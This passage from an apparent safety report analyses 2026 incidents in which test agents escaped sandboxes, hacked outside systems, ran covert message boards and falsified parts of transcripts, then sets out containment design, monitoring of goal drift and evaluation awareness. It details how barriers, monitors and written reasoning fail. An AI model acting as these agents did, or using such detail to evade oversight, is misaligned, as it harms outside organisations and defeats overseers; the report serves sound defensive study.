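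Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave agents impossible tasks with no working way to give up. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to join the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

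Anthropic has more direct evidence from replaying its research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model found its target gone, the model abandoned the task within four steps every time. When the replay started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time. The option to quit therefore seems to help most if the agent has it from the beginning.

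OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May, June and July but did not understand or act on them. OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June decision to let the run continue is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, where staff would expect hacking. Raftari also blames divided responsibility, because research, security and outside suppliers each had only part of the information. Anthropic admits to a related weakness in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

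Outside suppliers were involved in the Anthropic and Google incidents. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own security, but conceded that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the affair as a failure in the testing supply chain. That explains the open internet connections, but not what the models did once they were online. It also does not fit OpenAI's incident, which began on the company's own infrastructure.

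Closing every unintended connection would not have prevented every incident. Irregular reported three further test runs in which models that were allowed to use the internet acted against real organisations outside the scope of the test (Freestone, 2026, *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*).

Finally, the companies' reviews did not cover all the records. Anthropic's fourth incident is the clearest example, but OpenAI had a similar problem when it shut down the family of models behind the attack. Staff reported the shutdown complete by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. Even complete records may not be fully reliable, because Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

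Raftari tries to combine such factors in a formula:

risk = P × I × D

P is the probability that a system crosses its boundary, I is the expected impact, and D is the expected time before staff contain it. For OpenAI, D was about 12 days, from the renewed internet access on July 8 to the first containment measures on July 20. The formula works best for harm that builds up over time. It could badly understate the harm from stolen model weights, since the theft might take only minutes. Raftari has not tested his framework but proposes experiments that could prove it wrong.

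### What the incidents imply for systems that revise their goals

These agents were pursuing narrow tasks that people had assigned, and there is no evidence that they had revised their ultimate goals. Anthropic looked for goals beyond the assigned task and found none. Most of the OpenAI agents' activity can be explained as an attempt to get a passing score.

Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. This was the nearest thing to a change of aim. These agents often had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them. They had also received requests from other agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so their behavior looks more like misplaced teamwork than a new ultimate goal.

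Training changed how the agents behaved. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. It later reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting their surroundings, and that such attempts became more common over the course of one training run. A leak during training can therefore affect what a model does later, even if the model never rewrites an objective. This is a particular concern for systems that choose their own further training.

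The incidents also show that an agent can break into someone else's computers without having a strange or hostile goal. A reviewer inspecting these agents' objectives would have found only a security exercise. Containment should therefore not depend on whether a system's current goal looks harmless.

Systems free to revise their goals might break out less often, because they could drop an impossible goal, or more often, because they might adopt goals that require money, computing power or information from outside. The 2026 incidents provide no evidence either way. They also do not give a useful estimate of how often escapes would happen in other research. The six runs that Anthropic first identified amount to about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but they were hacking tests, in which the models had instructions to attack.

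Some of the remedies, such as testing network connections, keeping runs apart and accounting for every transcript, would work whatever a system's goals were. Others depend on knowing the task in advance. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved and to state in every prompt which systems the model may touch. In the example project, the agents would write their own objectives during the run, so nobody could check beforehand that each objective was achievable or list the systems it required.

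The company could instead give every agent one standing list of permitted systems, but written instructions don't reliably keep agents within bounds. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the assigned systems, the model stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. The agents in the example project would run for 60 days, so they could take far more than three steps after reading the list.

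## What would a secure facility consist of, and how far could it be relied on?

A secure facility has to work even when the system inside doesn't follow its instructions. No known standard describes a complete facility for research on open-ended goal revision, but security engineers and academic researchers have worked out many of the parts.

The engineers mainly want to stop spies from stealing model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for sites that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

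In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, when nobody yet knows what it can do or what its goals are. They pointed out that testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. They thought a proper container would block every unintended channel in or out and keep the logs beyond the system's reach. It would also let developers repeat a run exactly, keep simultaneous tests apart and return the hardware to a clean state afterwards. They knew of no software that did all of this.

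### The site and its staff

A person who gets into the building can steal a disk, plug in a device or pick up the radio signals computers give off. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore put all sensitive equipment in rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, no wireless devices and, where safety codes permit, no windows. People would enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff keep sensitive material in the open, or within 15 minutes if they lock it away.

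Radio shielding also helps contain an AI system, which Babcock and colleagues thought might signal to a receiver outside by adjusting its own computation. An inspector could trace every cable and pipe through the walls, measure signals outside them, and set off an unannounced alarm to time the response. Under the draft standard, the company's own security chief or site manager approves the site, but under a legal requirement, someone from outside the company would need to do so.

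Staff vetting and two-person rules guard against a single employee who has been bribed, threatened or persuaded. In the draft standard, only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the sensitive rooms unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Operations on the weights also need two people, and the software can enforce this by splitting a key between them. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the best that private companies can do without government clearances, but leave open whether it is good enough. An inspector would compare door records with the clearance list and check that a command from one person alone fails.

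The AI system itself might persuade someone to let it out. Babcock and colleagues cite role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. Fox (2024) reports in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. A few games between people are weak evidence about AI systems, but they are a good reason to limit who can talk to one and to ensure that nobody who does can release it alone.

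### Networks, computers and credentials

The facility's network should have no route to the outside (an air gap). This prevents an agent from reaching other people's computers and an outsider from reaching the agent. An inspector would check the air gap by trying to connect out from inside the test environment, both before and during the run, including indirectly through printers, backup systems and maintenance links. Raftari warns that controls that pass inspection individually can still combine to leave a way out, so the inspector has to test them in combination.

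Babcock and colleagues expected developers to add unofficial connections to air-gapped computers to get round technical problems, and noted that disconnecting a computer does nothing to protect the test records or the hardware. Data also has to enter the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues would hold all of it in a separate area for screening, because training data or code could contain hidden instructions for the AI systems inside. They concede that no known screening method is good enough against a skilled attacker.

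Each run should have its own computers, so that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox finds nothing belonging to another run. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one, is cheaper than separate hardware but less secure. Researchers were still finding ways out of leading virtual machine software when Babcock and colleagues wrote, and in July 2026 two of OpenAI's agents gained control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. Separate physical machines seem worth using for the most dangerous projects. An inspector could put a harmless marker in one run and look for it in the others. After each run, the inspector could also check that the machine, including the software built into its components, matches a clean reference copy.

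No two runs should be able to write to the same service. This rule would have prevented the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up on a shared package service. Agents still need software packages, but each run can have its own read-only copy, which staff delete after the run. The inspector would try to write to everything a run can reach, including places not meant for text, since the agents' second message board did not use ordinary files.

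The test environment should also contain no usable credentials, such as passwords or access keys for other systems. At OpenAI, many runs shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it as a starting point for gaining higher access. An inspector can collect every credential visible from inside a run and try each one on the facility's other systems. Removing credentials would not be enough if the air gap failed. According to Raftari, Google's Gemini guessed a password in one of its three intrusions and used credentials found in public code repositories in the other two.

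### Output, weights and shutdown

Reviewers need to check everything that leaves the facility, because it could carry hidden messages, harmful code or pieces of the model. Babcock and colleagues give the example of an image that conceals a message or exploits a flaw in the program that displays it. The safest outputs have a narrow format, such as a number or a short plain-text answer. Reviewers should open anything more complex on a disconnected computer first. An inspector can slip forbidden test items into the outgoing material and count how many get through.

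The weights need their own protection. Thiergart and colleagues would keep them in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network within the facility that runs only approved and digitally signed code. Hardware at its edge would cap how much data can leave per second, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to copy the model. The 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a cap of 4 kilobytes per second, a thief using the whole allowance for the full 60 days of the example project would get about 10% of it. The inspector would try to send data faster than the cap and confirm that nobody can reset the limiter from inside.

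Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The cap does little against small outputs, because a short harmful program could be sent out in a few seconds at 4 kilobytes per second.

Shutdown has to work without the agent's cooperation, so it cannot depend on the agent obeying a message or on software that the agent can change. Staff should be able to cut the power and the network from outside the test environment. The two-person rule should apply to restarting a run but not to stopping one, because the American security guidance on which the draft standard builds warns that requiring two approvals can be dangerous when people must act immediately.

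An inspector could order an unannounced shutdown during a real run, time it, and then search for anything still running. The search matters because OpenAI's shutdown in July missed one version of the model. A shutdown switch at the facility cannot stop a copy of the model that is already outside it.

### OpenAI's new isolation measures

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI redesigned its research environment, assuming that agents may find unknown flaws and take over any single machine or service. Risky or untrusted code from models must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

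High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a service that supplies stored web content for work that needs it. Other research may fetch live pages through this service with case-by-case permission. An inspector should examine this service closely, because in May agents used OpenAI's existing web-access service, which was intended for reading, to create material on an outside site.

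OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the research environment and look for gaps. This is sensible because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together create a gap. The company was also still developing a tool to stop tests across all its systems, by type of agent or task, and a way to end a test automatically if the staff on call do not respond.

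These measures follow the principle that no single control deserves full trust. But they do not include an air gap, and OpenAI designed them for a research operation that has to stay connected to many other systems. The example project would need stricter isolation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels describe how well an organisation protects model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

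| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access records | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers in guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider-threat programme | Two |
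| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, no personal devices near the weights | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5 as comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with knowledge well ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion. The levels are cumulative because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another; excellent software, for example, does not help if a thief can walk out with a disk.

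The experts agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some believed SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND presents the lists as a rough guide and advises against treating them as a compliance test, so a regulator could not simply copy them into law.

Companies do not say publicly which level they meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though she expected this to become less common. A company that did so would fall short of SL2, however good its other defences.

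RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The task force behind the draft standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments have the necessary powers, and that companies have too little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. A law requiring SL5 today would therefore effectively ban private projects for at least a few years. The Tier 4 requirement to protect weights against well-funded attackers corresponds most closely to SL4.

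### Keeping thieves out and keeping the system in

Unlike a thief, who starts outside the facility and wants a copy of something in it, the AI system starts inside, with computers to use and permission to run code. RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, and the system could do harm without taking any. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI system with the wrong aims as a kind of insider threat and expect defences against states to help with it, but their first draft includes no measures designed for it.

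In this facility, AI systems may generate and run research experiments outside the Weight Enclave, in confined environments on the wider network, using code that humans have not fully reviewed. This protects the weights well. But in research on goal revision, the system would act on those experimental machines, so they would need the strictest containment in the building.

Many measures serve both purposes, including the air gap and the vetting of staff. The conflicts are mostly about records. If the example project's 200 agents each process 10 million tokens a day, a full written record at about four bytes per token would come to 8 gigabytes a day, and the 4-kilobyte cap would let out only about 4% of it. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, but people watching for changes in a system's goals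 would want to read that reasoning. The practical solution is to store the full record inside the enclave and bring the reviewers to it.

Encryption causes a similar problem. The draft standard calls for chips that decrypt the model internally and hide their memory from the computer around them. A thief who took over that computer would learn little, but a monitoring program running on it would also detect little. The monitor would therefore have to be part of the approved code inside the protected area, which would make it harder for an outsider to install one independently.

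Saving every version of the system helps investigators but also gives thieves more to steal. If each of the example project's 12,000 versions included a full set of changed weights, the archive would hold 2.4 petabytes, or 2.4 million gigabytes. Some security designs erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. This could destroy the evidence of what the system had done, so erasure should never remove the only copy of the logs.

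Security experts often want very few people near the weights, in some cases only a few dozen, but containment benefits from additional observers who do not work for the project. A facility can reduce this conflict by letting observers see the system's behaviour without giving them any way to copy the weights.

### How much protection do several barriers give?

The example project's 200 agents would run for a total of 12,000 agent-days. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the outside world, and each would fail to stop an escape on one agent-day in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same agent-day is

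0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Over 12,000 agent-days, the chance of a breach would be about 1.2%.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a stolen administrator password or a faulty update. The chance of a joint failure becomes roughly

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000 agent-days. Over the whole project, this gives six expected breaches. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would not help, because the shared cause would disable it too. To bring the expected number of breaches from shared causes down to 0.012, the share of failures with a common cause would have to fall from 5% to 0.01%.

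Six is an average, and the breaches might not be spread out. If a shared failure always affected all 200 agents on the same day, the project would have about a 3% chance of a day on which every agent could get out. The average would still be six, but the company would probably see either no breach or a disaster.

These rates are invented, but shared causes matter in practice. During the OpenAI incident, a network control initially blocked an agent that had already got out of its sandbox, but the agent then got around the control through the shared package service. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that one manufacturer's mistake cannot expose the traffic. An inspector should check whether supposedly independent layers share passwords, suppliers, administrators or software.

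The figures are still too optimistic for a system that searches for weaknesses. The calculation counts a breach only when all three barriers fail on the same day by chance, but an agent that gets past one barrier may be able to stay there and work on the next. If it has a 1% chance each day of getting past the next barrier, it has about a 2.2% chance of getting past all three within 60 days. With 200 agents, the expected number of breaches is between four and five, compared with 0.012 in the original calculation, even though the barriers are fully independent.

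Agents that share discoveries would do better still, because only one of them has to find each weakness. Resetting every machine to a clean state each day would help by removing any access an agent had gained. In the example project, however, the agents keep their memories from one revision to the next, and those memories could include directions for getting past a barrier.

### Can anyone prove that a program is harmless?

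It would be better to check systems before running them and admit only harmless ones, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is harmless.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. The basic idea is that, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

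The argument about harm has four steps.

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can take any program and its input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes and does none if T runs forever. Applying Harm to it would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
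4. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. So the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible to compute, but they define it strictly, as a strategy that stops a system whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A facility doesn't have to meet that standard, because it may also refuse harmless programs. Refusing every program would be perfectly safe and easy to compute, but useless. The realistic choice is to admit only systems simple enough to check, or to limit what a system can do when nobody can check it.

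Melo, Máximo and colleagues develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). The impossibility applies to arbitrary programs, but engineers can still build systems from parts with proven properties. They can also add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. The filter needs an output to examine, so the system must stop after a fixed number of steps. This is easy for a single answer from a language model, but an agent runs in a loop that might never end, so the loop needs a limit as well.

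The filter still needs a way to recognise an unacceptable output, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. Checking every case in advance is not feasible, because an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible values. A facility can avoid part of the problem with cruder rules, such as allowing only whole numbers from 1 to 10. A program can easily check that rule, even though it cannot tell whether a scientific paper is dangerous.

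Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion of admitting only restricted programs. They thought it would fail for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, because such a system would need general-purpose code and information about the whole world to help with problems like epidemics. This is a serious objection to restricting a system that people want to use for everything, but it has less force against a research facility, which can study a narrower system and accept slower progress. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledged that people safely run billions of ordinary programs without any proof, although they doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

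Fox disputes the result on different grounds. He thinks containment depends on how a program works as well as on its final output. For example, someone watching a program's memory could read a secret written there, even if the program then erased it. Under this broader definition, a standard theorem that Alfonseca and colleagues also cite no longer settles the question. Fox still suspects it is undecidable, so his objection gives little reassurance to anyone designing a facility.

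The result is another reason not to rely on a single check at the start for systems capable of open-ended goal revision. The facility can restrict which parts of itself the system may rewrite, and halt the system after each revision until the new version passes the checks. Neither rule requires predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

### Using the results

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the view that most researchers consider the confinement of powerful AI impossible to maintain. This is reported opinion about systems more capable than those of the time, and it does not establish how long a particular barrier would hold. A more basic problem remains even if every barrier works.

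The philosopher David Chalmers proposed confining advanced AI to simulated worlds until people understood its behaviour. As Fox explains, Chalmers also recognised that a system that receives no information about the real world cannot help with real problems. If it does receive such information and people act on its answers, it affects the outside world without having to break out.

Babcock and colleagues describe a choice between light and heavy containment. Heavy containment severely limits what researchers can do with a system, for example by allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light containment was enough for the AI research of 2016 but probably would not be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

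The example project could accept fairly heavy containment, because the company mainly wants to compare numbers of discoveries. Experts could assess the discoveries inside the facility and send out only the totals. However, they would still remember what they had read after they left. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some valuable methods for building AI, and a cap on outgoing data would not prevent that.

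To use the discoveries, the company would have to release designs, code or instructions that its reviewers might not fully understand. It could test each one first and reject any that nobody could explain, but it would lose some of the most original results. The ones it accepted would have effects outside the facility, with the company's approval.

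## How would changes in a system's goals be noticed and acted on?

Staff can't tell from containment alone whether a system still resembles the one reviewers approved, so they also need ways to notice changes and rules for responding to them.

### Why a safety finding expires

Sheth and colleagues put the problem as a formula. They imagine an observer who has seen everything a system produced up to time t and uses that knowledge to estimate how much harm to expect from any output. Call that estimate Rₜ, and call the highest acceptable risk ε. A safety certification fails if, for some times t < u < v,

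Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

Here Aᵤ is the system's output at time u and Aᵥ is its output at the later time v. The output soon after the assessment is acceptably safe, but the later one is above the risk threshold. Anyone who took the first output as typical would have wrongly approved the system.

A frozen model that gives one dangerous answer in a million would eventually meet this condition too. But every test of a frozen model samples the same system, so more testing gives a better estimate of how often it fails. Once a system has changed, the old results describe only its previous version. The formula also doesn't specify how long a finding stays valid, which only experiments can show.

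The best evidence comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models work through harmless tasks and save short notes on what had succeeded, without changing the models' weights. Then they gave the agents harmful requests. On a set of browser tasks, the share that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%. All seven models got worse on all three benchmarks.

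The notes themselves caused the change. In a version of the experiment where the memory kept growing, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Most of the notes described how to complete a task, and the harmless tasks had given the agents no reason to record when to refuse. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

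Zhao and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps. Most of the decline in safety came early, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. A finding about such an agent could therefore be out of date after its first few dozen tasks, and a re-test scheduled for the end of the month would come too late.

Changes to weights can have a similar effect. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of risky tasks completed unsafely by SEAgent, the computer-using agent that plans its own training, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey treats it as an open question whether any self-changing system can stay safe over many cycles without human input. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents which start out well behaved can abandon their constraints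 when breaking them is repeatedly rewarded, and that the behaviour can spread from one agent to others.

### Do agents drift away from their goals?

The evidence on whether systems acquire new goals is more reassuring than the evidence on whether they lose caution. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, introduced a simulated stock market in which an agent must pursue one goal while messages and news push it towards another. All the agents tested drifted to some extent, and they became more prone to copying patterns in their own history as it grew.

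Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent's instructions told it to maximise profit, and the messages urged it to cut emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − B) / T

where G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and T is the total budget. An agent that put everything into the right stocks would score 0, and one that put everything into the wrong stocks would score 1. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero.

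The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and gave its history to newer models, with the original goal still in the instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure when they started without that history, kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in a harder variant only GPT-5.1 did. A similar test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

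Current agents are good at sticking to a task. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over about a thousand model calls each, and judged that they kept to the goal 96% to 100% of the time. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, departed more from its initial plan near the end of large jobs, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the game.

These agents were given a goal and were not invited to change it. In the example project, each agent would be allowed to choose a new goal every day after reading notes left by its earlier versions. The inheritance experiment is closer to that situation than the game-building experiment is. It also suggests that replacing the underlying model with a better one, while keeping the notes, may not undo drift that has already begun.

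### Keeping a record of written objectives

The simplest way to notice a change is to save every version of the agent's written objectives and compare each with the last. The agent must not be able to alter this record. A common method is to compute a fingerprint of each entry, a short string that changes if the text changes, and include it in the next entry. Any alteration to an old entry would then be detectable, as long as a copy of the latest fingerprint is stored where the agent can't reach it.

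In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a working system of this kind. Hope, an agent they have run since February 2026, talks to people over seven channels and decides for itself which changes to make to its own code. It made 1,085 changes in 161 days, almost seven a day. The software fingerprints each proposed change before and after a panel of AI models reviews it, and cancels the change if the two fingerprints differ. Any further edit voids the review. The panel's recent block rate was 63.5%, but Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share blind spots with the agent. Hope also cannot delete a protected core of written principles, which limits its freedom to revise its goals.

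A record of the text can mislead in two ways. Behaviour can stay changed after someone restores the text, as Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found in a small experiment. Tallam began with an agent whose self-description called for careful reasoning, changed the description to favour quick and confident action, and let the agent build up memories. A second model scored how strongly its answers showed the new style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories, it fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

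(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used one family of models and five tasks, so we can't rely much on the figure itself. But the mechanism is plausible and fits what Zhao and colleagues found about memory.

A system's written goal can also change while its behavior stays the same. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues switched an agent's written goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An inspector reading the record would have reported a complete change of goal, though the agents' behavior had not changed.

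### Repeating the same behavioural tests

Staff can freeze a copy of the agent after each revision and put it through a fixed set of situations. The benchmark in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works this way. It has 1,800 sequences of simulated trading tasks, each with five opportunities for the agent to update its saved memories or skills. After every opportunity, the benchmark freezes what the agent has saved and tests a read-only copy on tasks the agent has never seen, without giving the agent the results.

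The benchmark measures trading skill, not safety, but its results on forgetting matter for both. When agents forgot what they had learned earlier, the losses were concentrated in a minority of the sequences. With one method, agents lost on average about 0.5 points more than an agent that did not update itself, but 5.2 points more in the worst tenth of cases. If restraint disappears in the same uneven way, the average score of 200 agents could look fine even though a few of them had changed badly.

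Some tests have to stay hidden from the system. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights overnight and tries out the edits on small tests of its own. One night, those tests showed an improvement that a separate set of reserved tasks did not confirm. The problem gets worse if a system can edit its own scoring, because a higher score may only mean the test got easier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests using the old and new scoring on the same frozen versions of the system and comparing both with a protected reference.

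*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a self-modifying system could keep passing familiar tests while becoming harder to correct. One way to test for this directly is to tell the frozen copy to drop its current objective and check that it does. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) found several proposed measures of goal drift, all at an early stage, but no general criterion for deciding when an agent has drifted.

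The most serious weakness is that a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity suggesting that it took about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark to be tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

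It is less clear how much this distorts results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight reasoning models, where adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. In a long research run, staff can build tests from the agents' own recent work, and these should be harder to recognise than a standard benchmark.

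### Looking inside the model and reading its reasoning

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after a change. One method finds a direction in that activity that separates answers showing a trait, such as malice, from answers that don't, then tracks how far the model moves along it during training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a test of this idea by Nghiem and colleagues, who built a monitor using four kinds of training data and tried it on three others. The monitor distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, but it gave little early warning because it detected significant drift at about the point when the model's answers became measurably worse.

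Another method, model diffing, breaks the activity of two versions of a model into features and looks for those that have appeared or grown stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that, for many of these methods, it is uncertain whether the features faithfully describe what the model computes. A simpler problem with many goal-revising agents is that if an agent changes only its notes and instructions, its weights stay the same, and researchers have to compare the model's activity while it reads the new text.

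*AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an AI investigator, given various tools, could find hidden behaviours that had been trained into models. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that used a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only questioned it. They did help with some models, but these results are a poor basis for relying on them alone.

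Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check that reasoning for problems. OpenAI's monitors check the reasoning and actions of its leading models together for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI missed the signs at the time and is judging in hindsight, but the agents did write openly about what they were doing.

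A system may also leave important reasoning out of what it writes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that models very rarely wrote that they might be under evaluation, and treats that rate as a minimum because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 likewise seldom wrote down the evidence that its targets were real. Written reasoning that shows no sign of a new goal is therefore only weak evidence that the goal has not changed, though an open description of a new goal is strong evidence of a change.

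### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a revised agent would fail any one test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. So if an agent passes all 300, staff can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%.

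That is a low standard. If each of the example project's 200 agents met one situation like those in the tests every day, a 1% failure rate would mean two failures a day. But even this standard takes a lot of work to meet if every revision needs fresh tests.

| How the agents revise their objectives | Revisions in 60 days | Tests at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| All agents share one objective, revised daily | 60 | 18,000 |
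| Each of 200 agents revises its own objective daily | 12,000 | 3.6 million |

The larger figure comes to 60,000 tests a day. Hope's 1,085 changes would have needed 325,500.

Even 3.6 million tests would let some bad revisions through. If all 12,000 revisions had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about 590 of them would pass all 300 tests by chance. To be 95% confident about every revision at once, staff would need roughly 1,230 tests for each, or almost 15 million in total.

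The tests also have to be independent, and real ones seldom are. If the 300 tests were really 30 situations in ten different wordings, and an agent always reacted the same way to all ten, passing them all would provide no more evidence than passing 30, and staff could rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The calculation is meaningless if the agent recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, however many there are.

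Other assumptions would reduce the number. The most useful would be that small revisions leave most behaviour unchanged, so that old results still count and staff need to repeat only the tests a change could affect. Engineers treat ordinary software this way, but for AI agents the evidence is against it, because harmless notes about web tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. A developer who wanted to rely on this assumption should have to show that it holds for their system, for example by running the full set of tests after a sample of minor revisions.

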